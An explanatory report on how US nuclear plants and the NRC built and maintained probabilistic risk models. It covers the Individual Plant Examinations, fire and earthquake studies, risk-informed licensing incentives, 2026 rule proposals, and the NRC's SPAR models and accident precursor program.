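Modelling assumptions could change an estimate just as much. If a containment fails or operators vent it, steam may spread into rooms that house the pumps still cooling the core. Some analysts assumed the steam could disable the pumps, while others assumed water injection would continue. Analysts also disagreed about which improvised measures to count. They might count a plant's ability to pump fire-protection water into the reactor in one study but not in another.

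An assumption can even be the reason an examination reports a vulnerability. The licensee of the Summer plant in South Carolina reported that losing a signal of low water level in the storage tank would prevent the automatic part of the switch to containment water. Operators could have made that part of the switch by hand, but the analysts assumed they would not. The licensee judged this assumption conservative and planned to cover the matter in its accident management guidelines without changing the equipment.

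The third source was the data on how often the grid and the diesel generators failed and how likely people were to make mistakes. A lower figure could mean that the plant was better run or only that the analyst had made more generous assumptions.

In practice these sources are hard to separate. Some of the oldest boiling water reactors have isolation condensers, which cool the reactor by condensing its steam and returning the water. For some accident types, the estimates for these reactors were generally lower than those for later designs, which Camp and colleagues attributed partly to the condensers' reliability. But they also noted that some licensees had ignored leaks from the recirculation pump seals, which would effectively defeat the condensers. The lower estimates therefore came partly from the design and partly from omitting a way it could fail.

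The same doubt applies to Babcock & Wilcox and Combustion Engineering plants. Their estimates for blackouts and transients were lower partly because the industry believed their pump seals were less prone to damage. If that belief was correct, the plants really were safer, but if it was wrong, many of the studies contained the same error and comparing them would not have revealed it.

### One operator action, many probabilities

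Analysts had more freedom in choosing values for human error than for any other input. Camp and colleagues examined one action that nearly every boiling water reactor might require. If the high-pressure pumps fail, low-pressure pumps can still cool the core, but only after valves are opened to lower the reactor's pressure. Most plants have an automatic system for this, but their emergency procedures tell operators to block it, so in many sequences operators must lower the pressure manually. About 80% of the studies of boiling water reactors found this action important. Sequences in which operators failed to do it accounted for between 1% and 44% of a plant's core damage frequency.

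Even after excluding the highest and lowest values, Camp and colleagues found that the estimated probability of failure varied by one and a half to two orders of magnitude, or roughly 30 to 100 times. They found good reasons for many of the values. Analysts at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania used a high figure for a case that needed a controlled reduction in pressure, which is harder than simply opening the valves. One of the low figures at Cooper in Nebraska applied to a slow accident in which operators would have up to four hours to act. These are different tasks under one name, so their probabilities should differ.

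Other differences had no obvious cause. Fermi 2 in Michigan and Limerick in Pennsylvania used generally lower values than Nine Mile Point 1 in New York and Dresden, though all four analyses were fairly detailed. Camp and colleagues thought that valid differences between the plants might explain this but could not show it. The lowest value, a clear outlier, came from Susquehanna, another Pennsylvania plant. Camp and colleagues attributed it directly to the licensee's method of estimating human error. Many of Susquehanna's other human-error probabilities were similarly low.

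A spread that wide could determine whether a plant reported a sequence to the NRC. If, once in 1,000 years, a plant needs its high-pressure pumps and they fail, a 1% chance of operator failure puts the sequence at ten times the basic reporting limit, and a 0.01% chance puts it at a tenth of the limit.

Camp and colleagues concluded that much of the variation had reasonable explanations, but cautioned that consistent values across plants are not necessarily right. An analyst who assumes that a plant's training and procedures are average will get a figure close to everyone else's, and that figure may be too high or too low for that plant. Camp and colleagues also wrote that many licensees had failed to perform high-quality analyses of human reliability. If so, a human-error probability that matched those at other plants was only weak evidence that anyone had studied that plant's operators.

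### Earthquakes, fires and storms

On 28 June 1991, in Supplement 4 to the generic letter, the NRC asked for the studies of fires and external events that it had put off in 1988. This second round was called the Individual Plant Examination of External Events (IPEEE). In September 1995, Supplement 5 changed the recommended scope of the earthquake studies for certain sites in the eastern United States. The NRC received 70 submissions covering all operating reactors and summarised them in *Perspectives Gained From the Individual Plant Examination of External Events (IPEEE) Program* (NUREG-1742, 2002).

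The aims of Supplement 4 closely followed those of 1988, except that they included a qualitative rather than quantitative understanding of the likelihood of core damage.

For earthquakes, a licensee could choose between two methods. A seismic PRA combines the frequency of earthquakes of each strength with the probability that they would break particular components to produce a core damage frequency. A seismic margin study finds the highest ground acceleration the plant could very probably survive, expressed as a fraction of *g*, the acceleration due to gravity. Engineers call this the "high confidence of low probability of failure" capacity, which conventionally means 95% confidence that the chance of failure is below 5%.

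The two results cannot be added or compared directly. A plant with a capacity of 0.3*g* in a region that almost never has earthquakes may face less risk than an equally strong one near an active fault. A margin study shows that a plant can withstand a stronger earthquake than it was designed for, and which parts would fail first, but it does not estimate how often an accident would happen. A licensee that did only a margin study therefore had no seismic figure to add to the core damage frequency from its IPE.

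Among the 36 margin studies of normal scope, 14 found capacities of at least 0.3*g*, and the lowest was 0.12*g*. After the improvements that licensees proposed, no plant's capacity was below the earthquake it had been designed to withstand. Most of the seismic PRAs gave core damage frequencies between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴ a year. Those figures depended partly on which earthquake forecasts the analysts used, because the Electric Power Research Institute (an industry research body) and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had each published a set. Many licensees took the shape of the ground shaking from one set and the frequency of earthquakes from another, which makes the final figures harder to interpret.

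The plant walk-throughs may have been the most useful part of the seismic work, though they were the least mathematical. Under both methods, engineers walked through the plant looking for things that an earthquake would shake loose. They found unrestrained gas bottles, missing bolts, weakly anchored electrical cabinets, and block walls that could fall on safety equipment. Licensees at 70% of plants proposed improvements, many of them cheap. Almost all nevertheless reported no seismic vulnerabilities, preferring words such as "anomaly" and "outlier". The few who used the word "vulnerability" were describing much the same sort of problem.

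Fire was a larger source of risk than the first round of studies could have shown, because they did not cover it. Licensees estimated core damage frequencies from fire of between 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year. In about a quarter of submissions, the figure for fire was higher than the figure for all the internal events in the IPE, so the original estimate had left out more than half of the combined total. The risk was usually greatest in rooms that contained both something likely to burn and important cables or equipment, especially switchgear rooms and main control rooms. Many licensees had little confidence in their fire estimates, and several called them conservative, which is reason for some scepticism about the exact ratio of fire risk to internal-event risk. The NRC concluded more modestly that the studies gave no basis for dismissing fire as a source of risk.

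Only two licensees reported fire vulnerabilities, and one later withdrew its claim. The owner of Quad Cities in Illinois first found that large fires in the turbine building were a serious threat. It then redid the analysis, giving more credit to existing equipment, operator actions and some improvements that the first study had prompted, and concluded that the vulnerabilities had never existed. The second analysis may well have been more accurate, but a licensee has an obvious reason to look harder for errors in a bad result than in a good one. Outsiders would have found it difficult to tell whether the new analysis had corrected errors or was too optimistic. The owner of Millstone 2 in Connecticut moved some control cables in response to its findings. Across all plants, licensees identified about 240 improvements related to fire.

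The NRC left sabotage and terrorism out of the exercise. *High Winds, Floods, and Other External Events*, the NRC's chapter on storms and accidents, lists aircraft impact as a hazard, but licensees had to consider only accidental crashes. The agency completed the manuscript in September 2001, the month hijackers flew airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon. Deliberate attacks fit the method badly because an attacker can try to cause several failures at once and may choose the most damaging combination.

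### How much anyone had checked

The NRC said it had assessed whether each licensee's process was capable of finding vulnerabilities, but that its reviewers "did not attempt to validate or verify" the results. For most plants, they read the submission, asked about unclear points and judged whether the methods and assumptions were reasonable, but did not examine the supporting calculations. Only four plants received a second, closer review with a site visit. The NRC also warned that differences in method and quality limited comparisons between plants, and that anyone using the results for a regulatory decision should first consider how the licensee had produced them.

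Approval of a submission therefore meant that the licensee had made a credible search, not that the NRC agreed with the core damage frequency. That was enough for a program meant to find cheap repairs, because a misplaced valve is worth fixing whether the plant's core damage frequency is 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁴ a year. Approval is a much weaker basis for deciding that a plant is safe enough to be excused from a requirement.

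David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, attacked that second use in *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (2000). He argued that the studies rested on assumptions that experience had contradicted. They assumed that plants met safety requirements, had no design errors and did not suffer from ageing, although plants reported violations and design problems every year. They also assumed that the reactor vessel could not fail, underestimated workers' mistakes and left out the spent fuel stored outside the reactor. He did not consider them real risk assessments, because most of them stopped short of estimating harm to the public.

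Lochbaum's most effective evidence came from comparing near-identical plants. Wolf Creek in Kansas and Callaway in Missouri share a standard Westinghouse design, yet according to their owners' studies, some events were 10 to 20 times more likely to lead to core damage at Callaway. Lochbaum blamed the difference on the lack of minimum standards for the calculations.

The NRC's own reviews support much of this. The NRC acknowledged that most of the IPEs did not estimate risk beyond the site, though it had never asked for such estimates. The comparison of twin plants is also strong evidence, because twins have few of the design differences that explain variation between other plants. It is not conclusive, since twins can still differ in their procedures, their maintenance and the reliability of the local grid. Lochbaum is right in principle about design errors, because a model can include only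 the faults its makers know about. But the examinations themselves sometimes uncovered such errors, as at FitzPatrick.

He had weaker evidence for concluding that the results were too optimistic overall, because the errors that reviewers found ran in both directions. Summer's analysts gave operators too little credit, while Susquehanna's may have given them too much. Leaving out sabotage, ageing or spent fuel, however, can only make the estimated total too low, and analysts cannot work out by how much by being cautious elsewhere in the model.

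Operating experience could not settle the argument either. Between the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Lochbaum's report in 2000, American power reactors ran for roughly 2,000 reactor-years without another case of core damage. If the true average frequency was 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, the chance of seeing no core damage in that time was about 98%. At 10⁻⁴ it was still 82%, and even at 10⁻³ it was about 14%. This record was therefore good evidence against a frequency much above 10⁻³, but it could hardly distinguish between the values that licensees were reporting.

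## How did one-off studies become maintained models?

Joseph Callan, who led the NRC's staff, told the agency's commissioners that many of the Individual Plant Examinations (IPEs) were out of date by October 1997 (Callan, 1997, *Quarterly Status for the Probabilistic Risk Assessment Implementation Plan*). He reported that analysts had stopped using the IPEs to brief inspectors on individual plants. Inspectors would need other information, including the licensee's current probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) where one was available. Some licensees had evidently kept revising their models, although the 1988 letter did not ask them to. Over the next decade, the NRC gave the other licensees more reasons to do so, mostly rewards.

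### Permission in exchange for a risk estimate

In August 1995 the Commission adopted a policy statement on increasing the use of PRA in all regulatory matters, as far as the methods and data allowed, alongside the existing engineering rules. This approach became known as "risk-informed" regulation, in which officials weigh a risk estimate together with other evidence, whereas "risk-based" regulation would rely on the estimate alone. The statement did not require any licensee to build or update a model.

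Licensees had their own reasons to welcome it. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) describes how the NRC's stricter oversight after Three Mile Island frustrated them. In 1994 the consultancy Towers Perrin found that the NRC's official rules kept plants safe but that inspectors often demanded more than the rules required. Among the plant employees it surveyed, 41% reported retribution from the NRC for not meeting such demands. The study is good evidence that utilities wanted relief. It is not neutral evidence about inspectors, because utilities commissioned it, but the NRC's inspector general supported some of its conclusions a year later.

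But licensees had not made their IPEs for this purpose. In April 1995 the Commission asked its staff how to judge whether a PRA was valid and how to make PRAs more consistent. *Status of the IPE and IPEEE Programs* (Taylor, 1996) reports that by March 1996 the staff had completed 45 of 75 IPE reviews and could not conclude that the studies for Dresden, Quad Cities and Zion met the intent of the generic letter. Susquehanna's analysts had left out common-cause failures of the diesel generators, an omission that cuts the blackout estimate in the two-diesel example by nearly half. A licensee that used such a study to relax a requirement on its diesels would be relying on an estimate that understated the risk of a blackout.

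The NRC published Regulatory Guide 1.174 in July 1998. It describes how a licensee can use a risk estimate to justify a change to its plant or licence. The licensee has to show that the change preserves defence in depth (several independent layers of protection) and adequate safety margins, and that it will monitor the results. The change must also comply with existing regulations, unless the licensee is asking for an exemption. Finally, any increase in risk must be small. For core damage frequency, the NRC set these guidelines:

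- If the increase is below 10⁻⁶ a year, the NRC will generally consider the change without a detailed calculation of the plant's total.
- If it is between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, the licensee must also show that the plant's total is below 10⁻⁴.
- If it is above 10⁻⁵, the NRC will not normally consider the change.

The guidelines for large early releases, in which radioactive material escapes before people nearby can leave, are ten times stricter.

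A plant's total core damage frequency had mattered little in the IPE program, but now it could affect what the licensee was allowed to do. Texas Utilities applied under a draft of the guide to base its testing of pumps and valves at Comanche Peak on their importance to risk. For five days in July 1997, NRC staff and contractors examined the plant's models, backup calculations and data, which the agency had not done for most IPEs. They found that human-error probabilities were thinly documented, that assumptions about repairing equipment were optimistic, and that the models did not yet use the plant's own performance data. They considered these weaknesses minor and fixable. But Callan reported that the core damage frequency would approach 10⁻⁴ a year once it included external events and shutdown periods, so the proposal received extra technical and management review. The prospect of such scrutiny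 gave licensees good reason to improve their models before applying, though they could avoid it by not applying at all.

### Assessing risk before maintenance

The maintenance rule, 10 CFR 50.65, came closest to imposing a general duty on existing plants. The NRC adopted it in 1991 to make licensees check whether their maintenance was effective. At first the rule said only that licensees *should* consider the overall effect on safety when they took equipment out of service. Inspectors still examined these assessments and licensees' use of PRA in maintenance, and had completed 36 such inspections by the end of September 1997. The NRC then amended the rule, and since November 2000 licensees *must* assess and manage the increase in risk from maintenance before they begin it.

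The rule does not require a PRA for this, and any experienced engineer knows not to take one diesel apart while the other is broken. But 20 important components form 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible groups of three, and it is hard to judge all of them correctly beforehand. A computable model can evaluate them if it matches the plant. If a licensee changes the power supplies to some components, as FitzPatrick's engineers did, and leaves the old wiring in the model, the model could show two maintenance jobs as independent when together they would disable a whole system. A licensee that plans its work with a model therefore has a practical reason to keep it current.

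### When is a model good enough?

At an August 1997 workshop, industry representatives asked the NRC what counted as a "quality PRA" and when a licensee would need a full-scope one. Settling on an answer took about ten years.

The industry began with peer reviews. Owners of boiling water reactors organised them in the late 1990s, and in 2000 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, wrote a common procedure. Under it, a team of PRA engineers from other utilities and consultancies examines a licensee's model and records criticisms as "facts and observations" for the licensee to resolve. Peer review went further than the in-house review that the NRC had requested for the IPEs.

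Reviewers also needed an agreed standard for judging models. In 1997 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) began assembling a committee to write one, drawn from its own members, NRC staff, academia, industry and the national laboratories. ASME published the first standard in 2002, for accidents that begin inside a plant running at power. The American Nuclear Society (ANS) wrote standards for other hazards, and the two societies later combined their work into the ASME/ANS PRA standard. It sets out what a PRA must cover, such as common-cause failures, but mostly leaves the choice of method to the analyst. Many of its requirements come in grades, because some uses of a PRA need more detail and realism than others.

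The NRC endorsed both the standard and the peer reviews, with some objections and clarifications, in Regulatory Guide 1.200, which it published for trial use in 2004 and revised in 2007. A licensee that applies for a change identifies the parts of its PRA that the application depends on, shows that they meet the standard, and explains any unresolved criticisms from peer reviewers. The NRC's staff can then concentrate on the weak points instead of examining the whole model. A crude earthquake analysis may be acceptable if earthquakes barely affect the decision, but the same analysis could lead the NRC to reject a request to remove earthquake supports from a pipe.

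This saves the NRC a lot of work, but the reviewers come from the industry under review, and their colleagues will later review their models. Analysts who follow a standard can also study human error systematically and still get its probability wrong. The wide spread that Camp and colleagues found in the IPEs could therefore narrow without the estimates becoming more accurate.

### What a better model is worth

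A plant's technical specifications normally give the licensee a fixed time to restore broken safety equipment before it must shut down the reactor. The limit for one of two diesel generators is commonly 72 hours. Under the TSTF-505 program, a licensee with NRC approval can instead use its PRA to calculate a "risk-informed completion time" that depends on what other equipment is out of service. This time cannot exceed 30 days, and the outage can add at most 10⁻⁵ to the probability of core damage. A similar limit applies to large early releases.

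Consider the two-diesel plant again, and assume that losing a diesel affects only the blackout sequence. When workers take one diesel out for planned maintenance, the frequency of that sequence rises from 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ a year, an increase of about 1.36 × 10⁻⁴. The time allowed is:

10⁻⁵ ÷ (1.36 × 10⁻⁴) ≈ 0.074 years, or 27 days

The licensee gets 27 days instead of three. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor sells its electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour, each day of shutdown avoided saves $960,000 in revenue. Two such days would more than cover the NRC's highest 1988 cost forecast for a Level I and II PRA, without adjusting for inflation.

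The licensee also benefits from improving the model. Suppose fires matter too, and without a detailed fire model the licensee has to make a pessimistic allowance of 3 × 10⁻⁴ a year for them while the diesel is out. The time allowed then falls to about 8 days. If a detailed analysis justified an allowance of 5 × 10⁻⁵, the time would rise to about 20 days, a gain of more than 11 days without any change to the plant.

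However, the incentive is lopsided, because a licensee gains time by removing pessimism from its model but loses time by discovering new ways for the plant to fail. Suppose the diesel is out because it broke, and the cause might also affect the other one. With the earlier figures for shared causes, the chance that the second diesel fails rises from 5% to about 9.5%, and the time allowed falls from 27 days to about two weeks (leaving fires aside). A licensee acting only on the financial incentive would prefer not to find out whether the diesels share the cause. Peer reviews and the PRA standard are partly a defence against this.

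The NRC also attached conditions to such benefits. By 1997, if licensees used risk estimates to lengthen their fixed repair times, the NRC required them to commit in their technical specifications to a program for managing the risk of having several components out of service at once.

One approval can help a licensee get another. In January 2021 the NRC created a faster review for requests to defer or drop requirements that had little effect on safety. *Expansion and Use of Risk-Informed Process for Evaluations* (Zoulis, 2022) explains that the NRC at first treated an approved completion-time program as proof of a robust PRA. The licensee also needed a capable panel of experts to weigh the results. The first applicant wanted to retire an unreliable, obsolete system for starting backup feedwater pumps if the reactor failed to shut down during a disturbance. The NRC granted the exemption in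 under ten weeks.

A calculation with the NRC's own model put the frequency of the main accident sequence in this case at about 10⁻¹⁰ a year, far below the limits in Regulatory Guide 1.174. The staff still debated at length whether enough defence in depth would remain. They also considered whether a common cause could disable both the system that shuts down the reactor and the system that starts the pumps. That was sensible, because a figure as small as 10⁻¹⁰ depends heavily on assumptions about independence.

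In early 2022 only 27 of the 93 operating reactors had approval for calculated completion times or for a related program, under 10 CFR 50.69, that adjusts how equipment is treated according to its importance for safety. All 93 had approval for a less demanding benefit, control over how often they tested equipment. When the industry asked the NRC to open the fast review to this larger group, the staff hesitated because it had accepted models of varying scope for the test intervals. It eventually agreed, provided that the licensee had few or no unresolved criticisms from peer reviewers and had addressed any external events that mattered to the request. Some licensees had apparently built models only as good as they needed for the benefits they wanted.

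### A duty for new plants

The NRC took a more direct approach with newer plants. Paragraph (h) of the federal regulation *Maintenance of records, making of reports* (Section 50.71) requires holders of a combined licence, which authorises both construction and operation, to have a Level I and Level II PRA by the scheduled date for first loading fuel. They must maintain the PRA and upgrade it every four years until the plant permanently closes. It must cover more kinds of accident as the NRC endorses standards for them, and every kind by the time the licensee applies to renew its licence.

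So far this concerns very few plants. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) names Vogtle Units 3 and 4 in Georgia as the only two to have entered commercial operation under a combined licence. Owners of older plants must update their final safety analysis reports, which describe the plant and the analyses behind its licence, at least every 24 months. Section 50.71 does not require them to update their PRAs, so they have to keep a PRA current only if they rely on it for maintenance assessments or for some approval they hold.

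Part 53, a new and optional route for licensing commercial reactors, became final in March 2026. According to the eCFR's *Analysis requirements*, the licensee can use a PRA, "other systematic risk evaluations", or a combination. The law firm K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes PRA as central to Part 53 but "largely complementary" under the older rules, though Part 53 is looser than this suggests. The licensee must use its analysis to help choose the accidents the design has to handle, classify equipment by safety significance and set rules for operating the plant. A PRA suits those tasks well, but a company with a small, simple reactor might persuade the NRC to accept an alternative. The NRC has sought comments on draft guidance to help its staff review these alternatives.

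| Type of plant | Risk model required | Upkeep required |
|---|---|---|
| Older plants, licensed under Part 50 | No general requirement for a PRA | No general requirement, but particular approvals carry conditions |
| Plants with combined licences, under Part 52 | Level I and II PRA by first fuel loading | Maintain it, and upgrade it every four years |
| Plants licensed under Part 53 | PRA, other systematic risk evaluations, or both | Maintain it at least every five years, and upgrade it in line with accepted methods |

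In these rules, maintaining a model means updating it to reflect changes in the plant, while upgrading it means widening its scope or adopting new methods. Part 53 sets a deadline only for maintenance, which it requires at least every five years. A licensee that modified its plant just after an update could wait almost five years to change the model and still comply.

### The proposals of July 2026

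In July 2026 the NRC proposed broad changes to Parts 50 and 52, following a 2025 executive order from President Trump that called for a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. One change concerns section 50.59, which lets licensees alter their plants without prior approval if the alteration passes certain tests. For example, it must cause no more than a minimal increase in the frequency of accidents or the likelihood of equipment malfunctions. When the NRC last rewrote these tests in 1999, it did not let licensees use PRA to show that an increase was minimal. Under the proposal they could, if the PRA fully covered the alteration and the NRC had already accepted the model in another application. They would still have to preserve defence in depth and safety margins.

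Two other proposed sections, 50.220 and 52.220, would let licensees and applicants offer risk-informed alternatives to specific acceptance criteria. An alternative would have to provide the same level of safety, according to the NRC's public meeting slides, *Executive Order 14300* (2026), which give December 2026 as the estimated date for a final rule. All of these routes are voluntary. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that "the name of the game right now is optionality", according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

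These provisions would add new uses for a PRA without requiring anyone to have one. They would also make an accepted model more valuable, because its owner could make some changes based on its own calculation. The NRC would then depend more on having checked the model properly the first time, which is a concern when it is losing staff. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May that the departures included the agency's most experienced people, and that the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time posts.

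### Upkeep followed use

Licensees had the strongest reasons to maintain their models once they used them to plan maintenance or obtain permissions. They had done the IPEs in response to a letter, and many of the studies were out of date within a few years. But practical benefits were not the only reason licensees maintained their models, because the maintenance rule required them to assess risk and the NRC attached conditions to the permissions it granted. It is too early to say whether simply requiring licensees to maintain their models would have worked better. The two Vogtle units entered service only in 2023 and 2024, and they began with modern methods that the first IPE teams did not have.

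Relying on rewards was slow. Longstreth and colleagues note that in 1997 the NRC's inspector general asked why risk-informed regulation had neither lowered costs nor improved safety. By early 2022, more than 26 years after the policy statement, fewer than a third of reactors had approval for either calculated completion times or the related equipment program.

The rewards were also valuable only because the older rules were strict. A calculated repair time of 27 days helps a licensee that would otherwise have to shut down after three. Without the three-day limit, the licensee could take as long as it liked and would gain nothing from a better model. In an industry with few prescriptive rules, a regulator would have little relief to offer, so it would have to require the models outright or find some other reason for companies to maintain them.

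## Why did the NRC build its own models of every plant?

The NRC first needed models of individual plants to work out how close ordinary mishaps had come to a serious accident. In 1979 it set up the Accident Sequence Precursor program to study such events, called precursors, as the Lewis group had recommended. The Rogovin inquiry into Three Mile Island also wanted the NRC and the industry to evaluate operating experience systematically. When the Commission moved the program to its research office in 1998, it said the work should stay independent of licensing. Since the next mishap could happen at any plant, analysts needed a model of every one, and they had to be able to change the models themselves.

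### From event report to probability

Licensees must report certain shutdowns and equipment failures to the NRC. Staff at Idaho National Laboratory, a government research centre that does much of the NRC's risk modelling, compare each report with a list of criteria, such as a loss of offsite power or the failure of a safety system. About 85% of reports meet none of the criteria. NRC analysts examine the rest, and if a simple calculation cannot rule an event out, they make a detailed one. According to the NRC, a second analyst checks the work, and the licensee gets 30 days to comment on any event above the program's threshold.

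The calculation depends on whether the event disrupted the plant's operation. If it did, the analyst takes the disruption as given, treats any equipment that failed or was out of service as certain to fail, and lets everything that worked keep its usual chance of failing. Suppose the two-diesel plant loses offsite power while one diesel is out for maintenance, and the other starts normally. That diesel had a 5% chance of failing, and there was a 10% chance that nobody would restore power in time. The chance of core damage was therefore:

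1 × 1 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 5 × 10⁻³

That is one in 200, even though the working diesel ran as intended.

If equipment was broken but nothing disrupted the plant, the analyst multiplies the increase in core damage frequency by the exposure time, which is how long the equipment could not do its job. Losing one diesel raises the frequency at this plant by about 1.36 × 10⁻⁴ a year, provided the other diesel does not share the fault. Over 30 days the added probability is:

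1.36 × 10⁻⁴ × 30/365 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

The NRC calls an event a precursor if this probability is at least 10⁻⁶, and a significant precursor if it is at least 10⁻³. The broken diesel would be a precursor, and the loss of offsite power would be a significant one.

At some plants, the NRC raises the lower threshold for disruptions to exclude routine shutdowns, so an event counts only if it is worse than a lasting loss of the plant's main feedwater or its condenser. In March 2024, a transformer fire shut down the Waterford reactor in Louisiana and cut offsite power to half of its safety equipment. The analysts calculated a probability of 6 × 10⁻⁶, below Waterford's threshold of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, so the event did not count.

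Analysts also look for failures that overlapped. The NRC gives the example of a diesel that fails its monthly test and may have been broken all month, while workers had the other diesel out for maintenance for five days. At the two-diesel plant, those five days alone would contribute:

0.03 × 0.1 × 5/365 ≈ 4.1 × 10⁻⁵

This is nearly four times the figure for one diesel broken for 30 days. But analysts can miss such overlaps because licensees do not usually file a report when only one of several parallel sets of equipment fails.

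### What the precursors have shown

Significant precursors are rare. The most recent on the NRC's July 2024 list dates from February 2002, when the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio was found to have cracked nozzles and a badly degraded reactor vessel head. The NRC estimated that these and other faults at the plant added 6 × 10⁻³ to the probability of core damage. The analysis took well over a year. *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP)* (Travers, 2003) reports that the research office had to start a separate project to estimate the chance of a leak, which included laboratory tests of the damaged metal. This supports Lochbaum's complaint that risk studies assumed the reactor vessel could not fail.

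The results are also uncertain. A design fault at Point Beach in Wisconsin could have disabled all the backup feedwater pumps. The preliminary estimate for it was 7 × 10⁻⁴, with 90% confidence that the true value lay between 2 × 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, which is the threshold for a significant precursor.

In 2024 licensees filed 165 event reports, and 24 of them needed closer analysis. The NRC identified ten precursors that year, including one from an inspection finding with no event report. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) counts 74 precursors from 2015 through 2024, the lowest ten-year total in the program's history. But 16 precursors in the last three years involved failed diesel generators, which ties the record for a three-year period.

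Hunter takes the lack of a rising trend as a sign that licensees' risk management and the NRC's oversight are working. The inference is reasonable, but the evidence is fairly weak because two events, both losses of offsite power, made up about 65% of the decade's total precursor risk. One more event of similar size would have raised the total by about a third.

### From shared trees to plant models

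In the early 1980s, analysts studying accident precursors used two sets of simplified event trees, according to the NRC's *Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) Model Quality Assurance Plan* (2013). A simplified tree shared by many plants would miss a weakness like the one in FitzPatrick's electrical supplies. The Individual Plant Examinations could not readily replace these trees, because the NRC had let licensees keep their fault trees and choose their own methods. The agency instead had the Idaho laboratory build plant-specific models, which became the SPAR models.

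Accounts of when SPAR began differ. Ma (2013), in *When Model Meets Reality*, dates it to 1995, while Idaho National Laboratory's own history gives the late 1990s. The dates probably differ because SPAR grew out of the precursor program and had no clear starting point. *Simplified plant analysis risk (SPAR) human reliability analysis (HRA) methodology* records that the laboratory developed a method for estimating human error in precursor analysis in 1994 and later revised it for SPAR. (The S originally stood for "Simplified".) The laboratory also built 75 plant-specific precursor models. It described this work in two conference papers, both called *SAPHIRE models and software for ASP evaluations*, but the first gives the time taken as one year and the second as three. The models were thus in development by the mid-1990s, though the SPAR name seems to have come later.

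The models run on SAPHIRE, software that lets an analyst build and solve event trees and fault trees on a personal computer. Wood, Knudsen and Kvarfordt trace it to a program released in 1987. By March 2003 the laboratory had completed a more detailed set of 72 models. By 2015 the NRC had 75 models covering all 99 operating reactors, because some reactors share a model.

Each model covers one plant, but they all use the same conventions for naming components and drawing event trees. The NRC's *Status of the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk Models* explains that an analyst can therefore move from one plant's model to another's without having to relearn it. This helps a small staff that may have to analyse a plant in Georgia one week and one in Michigan the next. NRC staff also use the models to rate inspection findings and to help decide how to respond to an incident.

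The models start from shared data on how often equipment fails and people make mistakes, but analysts can substitute figures for a particular plant. The choice of data can greatly change the estimated risk. Suppose the owner of the two-diesel plant has records suggesting that its diesels fail 2.5% of the time, while the industry average is 5%. If one failure in twenty disables both diesels, the owner's figure gives a blackout frequency of about 5.4 × 10⁻⁶ a year, and the industry average gives 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, more than two and a half times as much.

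The owner may be right, but it may also have been lucky. A diesel with a true failure rate of 5% has a 36% chance of starting 20 times in a row. An average over many plants is less affected by luck, though it hides real differences in maintenance between plants.

### Checks and upkeep

The NRC tested its SPAR models by taking them to licensees' offices and comparing them with the licensees' own. By March 2003 it had compared 53 of the 72 models, and Travers reports that they captured 80% to 85% of total core damage frequency. By 2013 about 80% of the models gave a core damage frequency within a factor of two of the licensee's, which is close for this field. Two models can agree on a plant's total but disagree about how much a particular pump matters, so the NRC also compares the leading combinations of failures and the importance of individual components.

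Agreement between the NRC's models and the licensees' would be stronger evidence if the two were fully independent. The Idaho modellers rely on licensees for information about the plants, and they can correct differences when they compare the models. The NRC has acknowledged that some SPAR models contain apparently inconsistent assumptions about how much equipment is enough to prevent core damage, and that these often mirror inconsistencies among the licensees' models. It has used computer simulations of reactor accidents to check some of those assumptions.

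In 2006 the NRC's inspector general recommended a formal written process for keeping the models consistent with the plants. The NRC issued a quality plan that September. Under the plan, each plant has a "model of record", and analysts who find an error report it so that the laboratory can correct the model for everyone.

Reviewers, with help from industry experts, later examined one model for each of the two reactor types. NRC documents give both 2009 and 2010 as the date of this review. Given the limits on the laboratory's data and resources, the reviewers considered the models suitable for checking a utility's probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) and prompting questions about it. This finding does not imply that the NRC's estimate should prevail when the two disagree.

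The NRC also holds its own models to a looser standard. It generally aims for the least demanding grade of the industry's PRA standard and accepts that some elements will fall short. The SPAR models do not have to meet the NRC's quality guide for PRAs, which a licensee must meet to change its licence. The agency defends this by saying that it generally uses SPAR to categorise and prioritise events, not to justify relaxing a requirement. This distinction is fair, but a SPAR estimate can still lead to extra inspections for a licensee.

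Keeping the models current takes constant work. In 2015 the NRC aimed to make significant updates to 10 to 12 of its 75 models a year, which would cover each one about every six to eight years. Limited resources held it to six that year, and at that pace updating all 75 would take more than 12 years. It also made smaller changes to about 30 models for particular analyses and was refreshing the shared data in all 75. Analysts must check that a model matches the plant before using it. Even so, a licensee could rewire a system years before anyone thoroughly revised the NRC's model of that plant.

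### Adding fires, earthquakes and storms

The models originally covered only accidents that begin inside a plant running at power, excluding fires. By 2015 the NRC had added fires and external hazards to 22 of the 75 models. It based 18 of those on the external-event examinations of the 1990s and other available information. For the Vogtle plant in Georgia, it extracted the fire model from the licensee's much larger one, so even an independent model can depend heavily on the licensee's work.

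The NRC finished adding earthquakes to every model in December 2017 and had added high winds by 2020. As of July 2024, most models still lacked internal fires, internal floods or both. This is a serious gap, given how much fire contributed to risk at some plants in the 1990s studies. When a model lacks a hazard, the analyst looks for information in recent licence applications, the licensee's PRA or, failing those, the examinations of the 1990s. Often the analyst then judges whether the missing hazard could push an event over the threshold, rather than calculating an exact figure.

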